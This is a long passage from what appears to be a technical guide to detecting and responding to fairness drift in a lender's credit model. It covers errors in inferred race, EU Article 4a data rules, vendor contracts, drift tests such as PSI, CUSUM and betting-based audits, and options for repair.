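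Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, compared BIFSG labels with the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters. They found that the method correctly labelled 65% of Black voters and wrongly labelled about 7% of other voters as Black. Suppose the example lender used a method with the same error rates, that group B made up 100 of every 1,000 applicants, and that the errors were unrelated to approval. The method would label 65 members of group B and 63 members of group A as "group B". In the downturn, this mixed group would have an approval rate of 49%, instead of the 40% for the actual group B, and the impact ratio would be 0.85 instead of 0.69. Because 0.85 is just above the lender's limit, nobody would start a review.

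Mixing of this kind shrinks measured gaps, but real errors are not random. Xin and colleagues also assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for their postcode, age and sex. Black voters' premiums were about $2.66 a month higher than white voters' when race was self-reported. Mixing alone would have cut the measured gap to $1.71. The gap measured with inferred race was instead $3.42, because the method's errors followed local racial make-up and were also linked to price. The measured gaps for Asian and Hispanic voters came out too small. The design probably exaggerates the effect, since postcode was one of only three factors that set the premium. Even so, an auditor can't assume that inferred race always understates a gap.

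In lending, most of the evidence, though not all, suggests that estimating race understates disparities. Fisher and colleagues tested BISG on Los Angeles mortgage data, using invented surnames because the public data contain no names. The true impact ratio for Black applicants compared with white applicants was 0.87. The common method of counting fractions of people missed this ratio by about 10.6 points and made approval rates look more equal than they were. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) explains this error by showing that such estimates are biased unless the outcome is independent of race after accounting for surname, address and other recorded facts.

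Fisher and colleagues sharply reduced the error, to 2.2 points, with two changes. They used regression to find the group approval rates that best explained the decisions, given each applicant's race probabilities, and they adjusted the expected racial mix for applicants' incomes. But the method assumes that surname and address are related to approval only through race. This held for the surnames because the researchers had generated them that way. In a separate simulation, living in one area changed the chance of approval directly, and when that effect reached about 30 points, the regression did worse than the cruder methods. A downturn concentrated in certain neighbourhoods is this kind of effect, so the correction could fail when the lender needed it.

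A narrow margin of error is little evidence that a disparity estimate based on BISG is accurate. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) finds that random variation in BISG is usually negligible and that bias is probably the main type of error. More data would narrow the margin of error without correcting that bias.

### Drift in the inference itself

Inferred race might still reveal changes if its errors stayed the same, but the errors can change too. In the example above, with constant errors, the lender's measured ratio would have fallen from 0.96 at launch to 0.85, a visible fall but smaller than the true one.

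*Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) used voter records from six US states to study one cause, surname changes at marriage. BIFSG correctly classified 65% of Asian men but 55% of Asian women. Among Hispanic voters, the difference between men and women was 2.5 points at ages 18 to 25 and 9.7 points at ages 36 to 50. For Hispanic women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared it, the method classified 11% correctly by their current surname and 51% by their earlier one. If a lender's applicants became older on average, its figures for Hispanic women could therefore change even though it treated them the same as before. Figures for intersections of race and sex also call for caution, because the errors are concentrated there.

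The reference tables also go out of date. The U.S. Census Bureau published *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* in April 2026, more than five years after the census. Among the 1,000 most common surnames, all but one of those that had grown fastest since 2010 were predominantly Asian. Fisher and colleagues used 2010 surname tables for mortgage applications made in 2023. The Bureau has also revised its methods between releases, according to its *Last Name Data From the 2020 Census*, so switching to a new table can make the measured gap jump.

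A lender that infers applicants' protected characteristics should record which tables and software it used. When it changes either, it should recalculate the baseline with the new version and report both series for an overlapping period. A small survey of applicants, where the law allows one, would show whether the inference's error rates had changed.

### Late outcomes and missing ones

The lender needs data on outcomes as well as groups. It must wait to learn who repays, and it learns this only about the people it approved. Statisticians call this second limitation selective labels, because the system's own decisions determine which outcomes the lender can observe.

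In the downturn, the model approves 40 of every 100 applicants in group B, and 35 of them repay. It refuses another 15 who would have repaid, so they are missing from the repayment data. Since launch, the share of creditworthy applicants in group B whom the model refuses has risen from 23% to 30%. Over the same period, the default rate among approved borrowers in the group has risen from 9% to 12.5%. A manager who saw only the default rate might wrongly conclude that the model had become too generous to group B and tighten the cut-off.

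There are several partial remedies:

- **Credit bureau records** can show how refused applicants fared with other lenders. They cover only people who found a loan elsewhere, perhaps at a different price.
- **A statistical estimate** can assume that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with similar files. Concept drift can break that assumption, and so can anything a loan officer noticed but did not record.
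- **Test approvals** give loans to a random sample of people whom the model would refuse. This is the most direct evidence, but it costs money and can harm borrowers who default.

Test approvals cost the lender less in the high band, where 75% of the applicants the model refuses would repay, than in the low band, where only 21% would. But after the downturn, 12 of group B's 15 wrongful refusals are in the low band, so a lender that tested only in the high band would miss most of them. Making small loans to a small sample of refused applicants from both bands would be a reasonable compromise.

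The table counts a loan as repaid if the borrower has not defaulted within two years, and it assumes that the lender has usable group data.

| Measure, by group | One week | Three months | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the high band | Yes, from few applicants | Yes | Yes |
| Impact ratio | Yes, from few applicants | Yes | Yes |
| Missed payments among borrowers | No | Early signs | Yes |
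| Calibration among borrowers | No | No | Yes, for loans made at the start |
| Error-rate gap | No | No | Only with test approvals or an estimate for refused applicants |

The two-year figures describe people who applied two years earlier. If the downturn began in the lender's second year, the first full calibration check would mostly reflect conditions before the downturn. The measures in the top two rows are less informative about merit, but only they are available in time to prevent much of the harm. The launch figures for error rates and calibration also describe earlier applicants, since the lender must take them from older loans that an earlier model or a loan officer approved.

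### Article 4a: permission without a duty

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing data on ethnic origin, health, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. This prohibition probably also covers guessing ethnicity from surnames. It does not cover sex or age, so a lender can compare men with women without needing an exception.

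The AI Act originally offered an exception only to providers of high-risk systems. Since the 2026 amendments, *Article 4a* has extended it to deployers, and to providers of other systems. In Recital 9 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators explain that deployers' actions can also cause harmful bias and that there is a substantial public interest in correcting it. For a deployer, the processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. It must also meet six conditions:

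1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. The deployer limits re-use by technical means and applies strong security, including pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people under a duty of confidentiality can see the data.
4. The deployer does not transfer the data to other parties or let them have access.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
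6. Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The article also states that it creates no obligation for deployers to look for bias. In January, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) had supported the extension in principle in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), but warned that the word "may" in the proposal was likely to create legal uncertainty. They said legislators should state explicitly if they wanted a duty. The final text keeps "may" and rules the duty out. It also restores a test of strict necessity, which the proposal had dropped and the two bodies had asked for. The final text is clearer than the proposal, but a cautious lender may still decide that it is safer not to look for bias.

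The deletion rule fits poorly with continued monitoring. Suppose the lender finds in its sixth month that it approves too few people in an ethnic minority, and corrects this. On a strict reading, it must then delete its record of who belongs to that group. When the first repayment results arrive eighteen months later, the lender can no longer check calibration by group. If it had found no bias, it could have kept the data until the end of the retention period, so finding and fixing one problem would leave it less able to notice the next.

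The wording permits a more practical reading. Article 4a allows detecting bias as well as correcting it, and fixing a gap in approvals does not correct a calibration error that can't be measured yet. The lender could list each bias it is testing for and set a retention period that ends when the relevant outcomes are due. It could also keep monthly totals by group, score band and decision, which are no longer personal data if the numbers are too large for anyone to identify individuals. These totals preserve the baseline, but the lender can't use them to run a new model on past applicants and compare the results by group.

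The bar on access also creates a difficulty for providers, which need results by group for their own monitoring, and for outside auditors, which would want to check the underlying records. The article refers to "other parties" without defining them. Under the GDPR, a contractor that processes data only on the deployer's instructions is not a "third party", so an auditor working on those terms could arguably have access. But "other parties" may be a broader term, and an auditor that decides for itself what to examine is harder to treat as such a contractor. It is safer for the auditor or provider to supply code that the lender runs on its own systems, releasing only totals. The auditor can then check the calculation, but not whether the group labels are right.

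Xin and colleagues favour trusted third parties that hold demographic data and return results without revealing anyone's group to the company. That would suit US insurers and lenders that can't ask about race. In the EU, a lender could not pass on data it held under Article 4a, so the third party would have to collect the data itself on another legal basis, such as explicit consent.

The EDPB and EDPS did not address deletion or outside access in their discussion of Article 4a. The legislators kept the safeguards that already applied to providers. Those safeguards covered the data sets used to build and test a system, not years of monitoring by its deployer, which may explain why they fit monitoring poorly. The EDPB and the European Commission promised joint guidelines in 2026 on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact. A deployer should check whether the guidelines address either question and,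 until they do, record its interpretation and reasons.

### What the contract should settle

A lender that buys its model depends on the provider for much of this, and the lender has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. The Federal Reserve's guidance treats monitoring of vendor models as sound practice, and the contract has to make that monitoring possible.

For every application, including those refused, the lender needs a log of the input data, score, decision, date, cut-off and model version. The contract should let the lender export these records and keep them after the contract ends. If the provider stores only approved cases, nobody can reconstruct the impact ratio.

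**Notice of changes.** The provider should give notice before it retrains or recalibrates the model, changes a feature or alters a default setting, and should say which groups it tested. It should keep the old version available long enough for the lender to run both versions on the same applicants. Otherwise, the lender can't separate the effect of an update from the effect of drift. In the Upstart case, the lender changed its model before outside investigators had finished examining the old one.

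The lender and the provider should share group-level results with each other. The lender can send totals by group, with a minimum number of people in each cell, and the provider can report whether other customers have seen a similar change. The contract should specify the measures, the group definitions and the method of inference, because figures can't be compared if these differ. It should not entitle the provider to individual records that Article 4a would forbid the lender to share.

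**The right to test.** The lender should be free to run its own test cases through the model, to appoint an auditor and to give regulators the results. Some software licences forbid benchmarking or disclosure, and a lender may not notice such a clause until it needs the evidence.

The contract should also let the lender suspend the model without paying a penalty or breaching a minimum-use requirement. If suspension costs a year's fees, whoever can order it will have a strong reason to wait for more data.

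## Detecting a change without drowning in false alarms

With a baseline and a log of every application, the lender can look for drift in three places: the applicants' files, each group's approval rate, and the model's mistakes about each group. A change in one place may not appear in the others, so each needs its own measure.

### Changes in the applicants' files

Banks usually track applicants' files with the population stability index (PSI). It sorts applicants into bins, such as bands of income or score, and compares each bin's share of applicants with its share at the baseline:

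PSI = sum over all bins of (share now − baseline share) × ln(share now ÷ baseline share)

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the usual rule of thumb. A PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial one.

Suppose group B makes up a tenth of the example lender's applicants, and the bins are the high and low score bands. The table compares the downturn with an invented change in which the share of each group in the high band falls by 25 percentage points.

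| Change | PSI, all applicants | Approval gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downturn, mostly affecting group B | 0.02 | 18 points | 0.69 |
| Both groups lose 25 points from the high band | 0.26 | 5 points | 0.89 |

The PSI barely rises after the change that harms group B, because most applicants belong to group A. In the second case, it indicates a substantial change even though the approval gap is the same as at launch. That alarm may still matter to the lender's business, but it isn't evidence of unfairness.

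Calculating the PSI separately for each group solves the first problem. In the downturn it is 0.42 for group B and 0.01 for group A. But even separate PSIs can't reveal concept drift, in which the same inputs come to predict different outcomes. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a debt-collection model whose inputs may stay stable while inflation or higher interest rates make customers less able to pay.

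Small samples can also make the PSI raise false alarms. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested this by drawing a daily batch of records from an unchanged census dataset for 30 simulated days and counting the days on which the PSI reached an alarm threshold of 0.2. With 50 records a day, the PSI reached the threshold on all 30 days. With 100 records, it did so on an average of 29 days, with 150 on 12 days, and with 200 on fewer than two.

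Part of the cause is that chance raises the PSI more in small samples. When nothing has changed, the PSI averages roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of applications. If group B sends 40 applications a month and the lender uses ten bins, that average is more than 0.2. With two bins it is about 0.03, so a lender should use few bins for a small group.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is a common alternative. It finds the largest difference between two cumulative distributions, such as the shares of applicants below each income level now and at launch, and calculates how likely a difference that large would be by chance. In Singh's experiment, the KS test raised an alarm on fewer than one day in 30, on average, at every batch size. A single test at the 5% level should give one or two false alarms in 30 days, so this rate is suspiciously low. Singh's figures are also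 identical with and without a correction for multiple testing, so the software may have applied the correction in both cases.

With large samples, the KS test can flag changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a population of 100,000 in which the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a p-value of 0.15%, although few lenders would care about a difference of half a percentage point.

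### How many decisions a test needs

Approval rates by group are closer to what the law is concerned with, but they are noisy. For a single test of whether the approval gap has changed, the number of decisions needed from each group is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(A) × (1 − p(A)) + p(B) × (1 − p(B))] ÷ d²

Here p(A) and p(B) are the new approval rates and d is the change in the gap. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size d (80% power).

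In the downturn the gap widens from 5 points to 18, so d is 0.13:

n = 7.84 × (0.58 × 0.42 + 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ 0.13² ≈ 224

At 40 decisions a month from each group, that takes nearly six months. The calculation treats the launch gap of 5 points as known exactly. If that gap was estimated from a small sample, the lender needs more data.

Extra applicants from group A help the lender detect a change sooner, but only up to a point. If group A sends 360 applications a month and group B sends 40, the lender needs about 124 decisions from group B, which takes just over three months. Beyond that point, the wait depends mainly on how many people apply from group B, even if many more apply from group A.

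Smaller changes take far longer to detect. If the gap widened from 5 points to 10, the lender would need about 1,550 decisions from each group, or more than three years at 40 a month. Comparing intersections, such as the women in each group, slows detection further. If women make up half of each group, that comparison has 20 decisions a month from each side, and even the downturn's 13-point change would take nearly a year to confirm.

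The lender can also rearrange the formula to find the smallest change it has an 80% chance of detecting. With 40 decisions a month from each group, that is about 31 points after one month and 9 points after a year. Publishing this figure beside each result would stop readers from mistaking a lack of data for evidence of fairness. For example, in Roy and colleagues' synthetic hospital data, an error-rate gap of 11 points between age groups was not statistically significant for any of 16 diseases, but the smallest gap the audit could reliably have detected was 33 points.

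Detecting a change in error rates takes even more data, because a test of wrongful refusals can use only creditworthy applicants. In the downturn, the gap between the two groups' wrongful refusal rates widens from under two percentage points to about eight. Detecting that change would take about 760 creditworthy applicants from each group. Group B submits 40 applications a month, and only half of its applicants are now creditworthy, so collecting enough data would take more than three years, even if the lender knew which refused applicants would have repaid.

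The mix of files within each group can give a much earlier warning. Group B's share in the high band falls from 50% to 20%, and about 20 applicants are enough to detect a drop that large. The lender could notice it within two weeks and would know to examine group B, though it would not yet know whether the model was treating the group unfairly.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A lender that can't wait six months may be tempted to test every week. If it tests an independent batch each week at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

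1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

Weekly tests would produce, on average, two or three false alarms a year for each measure and each pair of groups. They would also be poor at finding real drift. With about nine decisions a week from each group, a test would raise an alarm in roughly 9% of weeks after the downturn, compared with 5% when nothing had changed, so staff would have little reason to take any single alarm seriously.

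Testing after every new decision is no better. *Who Drifted* (2026) examined a common version of this practice in automated evaluations of language models, which repeats a test on a moving window of recent results after each observation. Where nothing had changed, the test raised an alarm in 75% of the data streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

One remedy, called a Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 52 weekly tests, each would use a level of about 0.1%. This keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm below 5%, but each test needs more than twice as many decisions to have the same chance of detecting a real change.

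Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish between a guarantee that a monitor is probably right at any given moment and a stronger guarantee that it is probably right throughout its run. A monitor with only the first guarantee will almost certainly be wrong at some point if it runs long enough. A lender should ask monitoring software vendors which guarantee they offer.

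### CUSUM: adding up small changes

The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, comes from industrial quality control. Instead of judging each month separately, it keeps a running score of how far the results exceed their usual level:

C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + S(t) − μ − k)

S(t) is this month's approval gap, μ is the baseline gap and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The score starts at zero and can't fall below it. An alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold, h.

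A common choice for k is half the change the user wants to detect. According to *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university course slides, this gives the shortest average delay for a change of that size among charts with the same average time between false alarms. For the lender's 13-point change, k is 6.5 points. Suppose h is 22 points and the monthly gaps after the downturn are 18, 9, 20 and 25 points:

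1. In the first month the score is 0 + 18 − 5 − 6.5 = 6.5.
2. In the second, the gap happens to be small and the score slips to 4.
3. In the third it rises to 12.5.
4. In the fourth it reaches 26, which passes the threshold and sounds the alarm.

A low month delays the alarm without erasing the earlier evidence. During a stable period, the allowance keeps pulling the score back towards zero, so chance variations seldom build up.

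A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of a real change. With 40 decisions a month from each group, the lender's monthly gap varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 11 points. For a threshold of 22 points, a standard approximation for normally distributed data gives an average delay of about four months and an average of about four and a half years between false alarms. Raising the threshold to 33 points increases the average delay to between five and six months and the average time between false alarms to more than 15 years.

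These figures are for one comparison. A lender that runs ten independent comparisons at the lower threshold should expect a false alarm about every five months.

### Tests of CUSUM on fairness measures

Two studies from 2026 tried CUSUM on fairness measures, both with simulated shifts. Roy and colleagues tracked the error-rate gap between patients with commercial insurance and those with Medicaid (US public insurance for people on low incomes) or no insurance. They ran the monitor 48 times, on three randomly generated groups of synthetic patients for each of 16 diseases. Each reading covered 1,200 patients. From the twentieth reading on, they widened the gap by suppressing more and more of the correct high-risk predictions for Medicaid and uninsured patients.

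| Alarm threshold, in baseline standard deviations | Shifts detected, out of 48 | Average delay when detected, in readings | False alarms | Average readings between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 1.5 | 59 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 | 2.5 | 27 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 | 2.9 | 11 | 52 |

A stricter threshold cut false alarms by four-fifths and missed only three more shifts. The average delays look short partly because they leave out the shifts the monitor never detected. They are also short only for a large hospital. A delay of 2.5 readings is 3,000 patients, and a lender with 80 applicants a month would need more than three years to see that many people. The monitor also had the true outcomes it needed for each reading, but the lender would have to wait to see whether borrowers repaid.

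At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three random sets of patients, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. The set with most of the misses had the noisiest baseline, so the method had automatically given it a higher threshold. Roy and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one population may not suit another. This is a problem for drift monitoring because the population may change.

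*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) used CUSUM to monitor differences in positive prediction rates between groups. The study adjusted models in areas such as lending, health and education to make these rates more equal, then simulated the gap gradually returning 60% of the way to its original size. The monitor added up any excess above 11 percentage points (10 plus a one-point allowance) and sounded an alarm when the total passed 10 points.

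The monitor flagged nine of the 21 combinations of model and dataset within two steps of launch because the adjustment had never brought their gaps below 10 points. It flagged five more after seven or eight steps of the simulated shift. It never flagged the other seven. In six of these, the gap never reached 10 points, so no alarm was warranted. In the seventh, the gap rose from 1 point to about 13, but the excess did not build up enough to trigger an alarm before the simulation ended.

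The nine early alarms show that a monitor can catch a failed repair as well as later drift. The evidence on drift itself is limited, because all five models that the monitor flagged during the shift used the same law school data, and the study does not report a false-alarm rate. With Narla's settings, the example lender would detect the downturn in about two months on average, but its monthly figures are so noisy that it would also get a false alarm about once a year.

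The two studies show that deployers need to test CUSUM's settings on their own data and at their own volume, but neither shows how CUSUM performs on drift in a live system.

### Testing by betting

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) gives auditors a method for checking the results as often as they like. An imaginary bettor starts with $1 and bets that the system is unfair. If the system is fair, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, so a large gain is evidence of unfairness.

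The simplest version tests whether two groups have equal approval rates. The lender's gap was already 5 points at launch, so it needs the version that tolerates a gap of size ε:

1. Before seeing the next pair of decisions, one from each group, the bettor chooses a stake, λ.
2. The bettor then sees the decisions, Ŷ(A) and Ŷ(B), each of which is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal.
3. The bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ × (Ŷ(A) − Ŷ(B) − ε).
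4. If the wealth reaches 1/α, the auditor stops and concludes that the gap exceeds ε. Otherwise the bettor repeats the process with the next pair.

With α at 5%, the auditor stops at $20. Suppose the lender sets ε at 5 points and the stake at 0.25. If the model approves the applicant from group A and refuses the one from group B, the bettor's wealth grows by about 24%. If it does the reverse, the wealth shrinks by about 26%. If both applicants get the same decision, the bettor loses just over 1%. At the launch approval rates, these gains and losses balance, so the expected wealth stays at $1.

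Repeated checks are allowed because the bets can't be expected to make money when the system is fair. A bettor who starts with $1 therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, the bettor could plan to stop at $20 and expect to end with more than $1. The general form of this result, Ville's inequality, limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the test, however often anyone checks.

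To catch gaps in either direction, the auditor splits the starting money between two bettors and stops if either multiplies its share by 40. The lender mainly wants to know whether group B is doing worse, so one bettor is enough.

In the downturn, a stake of 0.25 would typically reach $20 after about 180 pairs, or four and a half months at 40 pairs a month. That is close to the best possible result, because 0.25 is nearly the ideal stake for a change of that size. The lender wouldn't know the ideal stake in advance, so the method of Chugg and colleagues starts the stake at zero and adjusts it as results come in, which usually takes longer.

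A larger tolerated gap also delays detection. If the lender set ε at 10 points, the excess in the downturn would be 8 points instead of 13, and detection with a well-chosen stake would take nearly a year.

A long stable period can also slow the test down. With a fixed stake of 0.25, the bettor would typically lose almost everything over a year with the gap steady at 5 points. If the downturn came next, the bettor would need nearly 16 months to recover the losses and reach $20. An adaptive stake loses less because it shrinks when there is nothing to win. Some newer methods start a fresh bet at every step and add up the results. They control the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one.

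Chugg and colleagues compared a betting test with conventional tests on credit, census and health insurance data. Conventional tests repeated without a correction were occasionally faster, but only with false-alarm rates above 50%. The betting test stayed within its false-alarm limit and was almost always faster than the corrected tests. When the researchers simulated drift by replacing a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, the corrected tests sometimes exceeded their false-alarm limits, while the betting test did not. The betting test may miss a gap that soon closes.

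*Who Drifted* also found an advantage for betting-type tests. One such test detected a subtle real change without needing separate data for tuning. A carefully tuned relative of CUSUM kept its false alarms within the limit but missed that change.

For the lender, CUSUM is probably the better routine monitor, because its score returns to zero in stable periods, so it can still detect a later change. The betting method is more useful when someone may dispute the finding, because its error limit holds however often the auditor checked the data and doesn't depend on guessing how noisy the data are.

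### Runtime monitors

The lender can use CUSUM and betting to decide when to raise an alarm. A runtime monitor instead updates its estimate of the fairness measure after each event and includes a margin of error. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) simulates a bank whose lending affects its customers' credit scores. The monitor estimates the current difference between two groups' average scores without access to the bank's model.

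It does need a rule for how each event changes the average. In their example, a repayment raises one borrower's score by one point, so the average for a group of N people rises by 1/N. The monitor must see each applicant's group and score, the bank's decision and any repayment or default. The researchers also assume that the repayment or default occurs at the same step as the decision, although they note that it may come later in practice.

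A downturn would break the rule, because it lowers the scores of people who have never dealt with the bank. Cano and colleagues show that a monitor needs some assumption of this kind, since no monitor can estimate every fairness measure if conditions may change in any way. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) extends the same group's monitors for more stable systems, adding versions whose estimates are probably correct at all times.

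### What stays hidden without outcomes

Suppose a new employer moves to an area where many members of group B live, and group B's low-band applicants become much more likely to repay. Their files look the same as before, so the model still refuses 70% of them, and more of those refusals are now mistakes. The PSI, the impact ratio and the approval gap all stay the same, so more monitoring of files and decisions would not reveal the harm.

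Even when approvals change, files and decisions alone aren't enough to tell whether the error-rate gap has widened, because either label shift or covariate shift can lower the impact ratio.

Even after repayment data arrive, it takes time to collect enough outcomes to detect a change in calibration. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a monitor that can be checked repeatedly. It caught 96% of simulated drifts that began in part of the data and spread, with an average delay of 1,919 observations. In the downturn the lender approves 16 applicants a month from group B, so it would need ten years to collect that many outcomes from them.

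The delays in the table are for the lender's downturn, with 40 decisions a month from each group and usable group data.

| Method | Data needed | Likely delay | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI for each group, with two score bands | Files and groups | About a month | Alarms when fairness is intact; misses concept drift |
| Single test of the approval gap | Decisions and groups | Nearly six months for 80% power | Many false alarms if repeated without a correction |
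| CUSUM on the approval gap, with a threshold of 22 points | Decisions, groups and a reliable baseline | About four months on average | The threshold may not suit a changed population |
| Betting on the approval gap | Decisions, groups and a tolerated gap | About four and a half months at best | Can be slow after a long stable period; may miss a brief gap |
| Runtime monitor of average credit scores | Scores, groups, decisions, repayments and a rule for how scores change | New estimate after each event, once repayments are known | Wrong estimates if outside events change the scores |
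| Single test of the error-rate gap | Groups and outcomes, including for refused applicants | More than three years, plus the repayment period | Outcomes for refused applicants are missing |

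## Responding when fairness has slipped

A lender that monitors its approval gap with CUSUM would typically get an alarm about four months into the downturn. The repayment data that could fully explain the alarm may be two years away, so the lender has to act before it knows the cause. A workable order is:

1. Confirm the alarm.
2. Limit the harm to people who are applying now.
3. Find the cause.
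4. Choose a repair that suits the cause.
5. Test the repair.
6. Record what happened and why.
7. Put right the decisions made while the system was out of bounds.

### Confirming the alarm and limiting harm

The lender should first rule out ordinary causes, such as a data feed that has stopped supplying incomes, a new surname table in the software that infers ethnicity, or a cut-off that a colleague changed. A very small group can also produce a large gap. In one criminal-justice model, Narla measured an error-rate gap of 1.000, the largest possible. Removing the smallest groups, seven Asian defendants and one Native American, reduced the gap to 0.296.

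The next check needs new applications, because the batch that set off the alarm may look bad partly by chance. A full test of the approval gap would take nearly six months, but checking the mix of group B's applications takes about two weeks to confirm a change as large as the one in the downturn.

While the model is still in use, loan officers could review every refusal in the low band, where most of group B now falls. With 360 applications a month from group A and 40 from group B, they would review about 133 files a month, about 29 of them from people who would repay. The review should cover both groups, because reviewing only group B's refusals would treat applicants differently based on their group.

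If the lender lacks the staff for this, or the harm is severe, it can suspend the model and switch to the fallback it tested before launch. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a lender in the EU may be required to suspend the model.

### What the score bands reveal

The lender can narrow down the cause by comparing the approval rate and the default rate among borrowers in each score band with the baseline. It should do this separately for each group.

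| Approvals within each band | Defaults within each band | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The mix of applicants has moved | Ask whether the policy is still justified, and look for an alternative |
| Unchanged | Lower for group B in the low band | The score overstates group B's risk | Correct the score |
| Unchanged | Higher, perhaps more so for one group | Label shift or concept drift | Recalibrate, then check each group |
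| Changed for both groups on the same date | Not yet known | A new cut-off, a software update or a data fault | Reverse the change |
| Changed for group B only | Not yet known | A faulty data source, staff overrides or a change in the finer details of the files | Compare logs and files |

The downturn fits the first row. The model still approves 80% of the high band and 30% of the low band in both groups. As at launch, about 6% of its high-band borrowers and about 17% of its low-band borrowers default. If group B had group A's mix of files, the model would approve 58% of both groups, so the mix accounts for the whole 18-point gap.

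The gap therefore exists even though the score is working as designed. The lender has to ask whether its policy is still justified now that it excludes far more of group B, and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The lender could use a different model, offer a smaller first loan to people just below the cut-off, or consider a longer payment history, so that a recent loss of income counts for less.

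To search for another model, the lender can train many candidates, discard those that are clearly worse at predicting repayment, and compare the rest by group. Suppose one candidate would approve 57% of group A and 48% of group B. The lender would make almost the same number of loans as it does now, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.69 to 0.84. If the candidate produced 21 bad loans per 400 applications, compared with 20 under the current model, the lender would have to explain why avoiding one more bad loan justifies keeping the larger gap. Without such a search, the lender could not show a court that no better option existed.

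Suppose instead that defaults among group B's low-band borrowers fall from 17% to 8%, while approvals in the band stay at 30%. The score now overstates their risk, and the lender is probably refusing more people who would repay. The check has to include approvals because a tighter cut-off would also lower defaults, by limiting loans to the safest low-band applicants, even if the score was no less accurate than before.

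This second diagnosis is slow. The lender needs about 76 low-band borrowers from group B to detect such a fall, by the formula used earlier for approval rates. At about ten a month, that takes eight months of lending, and the lender must then wait to see whether those borrowers repay. Missed payments would give an earlier but weaker signal.

An unchanged default rate among approved applicants doesn't completely rule out a problem with the score either, because refused applicants may have become better risks. Only test approvals or credit bureau records would show that.

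### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | Speed | Data needed | How it can fail | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of refusals | Days | The refused files | Reviewers defer to the score or add biases of their own | Low if it covers every group |
| New cut-off for everyone | Days | Recent scores and decisions by group | More defaults; the gap may barely narrow | Fairly low, but the lender must justify the new cut-off |
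| Recalibration | Weeks, once outcomes arrive | Recent outcomes | The largest group dominates the correction | Low if the same for all; high if separate by group |
| Retraining | Months | Recent files and outcomes, including some for refused applicants | The new model learns a new bias | Moderate; may be a substantial modification in the EU |
| Group-specific adjustment | Days | Every applicant's group at the time of the decision | Wrong group labels; equal rates that help nobody | High |
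| Suspension | Hours | The fallback's results by group | The fallback is slower or less fair | Low, unless the fallback discriminates |

Human review is a reasonable temporary measure but a weak permanent repair, because people's decisions can also discriminate indirectly. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, paid higher grants to students who lived away from home, and its staff visited some of them to check for fraud. According to NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024), employees choosing whom to visit looked first at the distance to the parents' home, which is usually shorter for students with a migration background. Background was not a criterion, but the result was still indirect discrimination. Reviewers at the lender would need criteria that someone had checked for unequal effects across groups, and the lender would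 have to monitor their decisions as it monitors the model's.

Moving the cut-off for everyone is simple, but in the downturn it would be expensive. To bring the impact ratio back to 0.85 while still approving 80% of the high band, the lender would have to raise approvals in the low band from 30% to about 52%, or 22 more loans per 100 applicants. Only 15 of the 70 low-band applicants it now refuses would repay, so at least 7 of the 22 new borrowers would default even if the lender chose perfectly, and about 17 would if it chose at random.

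Recalibration would not help with the downturn, because the scores are still calibrated. It would help only a little where group B's low-band defaults have fallen from 17% to 8%. Group B makes up only about a sixth of low-band borrowers, so that fall lowers the band's overall default rate by about 1.5 points. A correction fitted to all borrowers would therefore remove only about 1.5 points of group B's error of nearly 9 points. Updates in the surgical study similarly helped men more, who were the great majority of patients.

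Deployers can retrain the model with new information that helps explain the change. If a new employer has made jobs in one area more secure, data on job tenure might capture that without the model using group membership. Adding postcode could capture it too, but postcode may stand in for ethnicity and cause problems later. Deployers can also train the model to minimise error for whichever group it serves worst. Barrainkua and colleagues describe this approach as suited to settings such as healthcare, where people are unwilling to sacrifice accuracy for equal rates. It requires group data during training, but the finished model can make decisions without them.

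### When corrections after training help or harm

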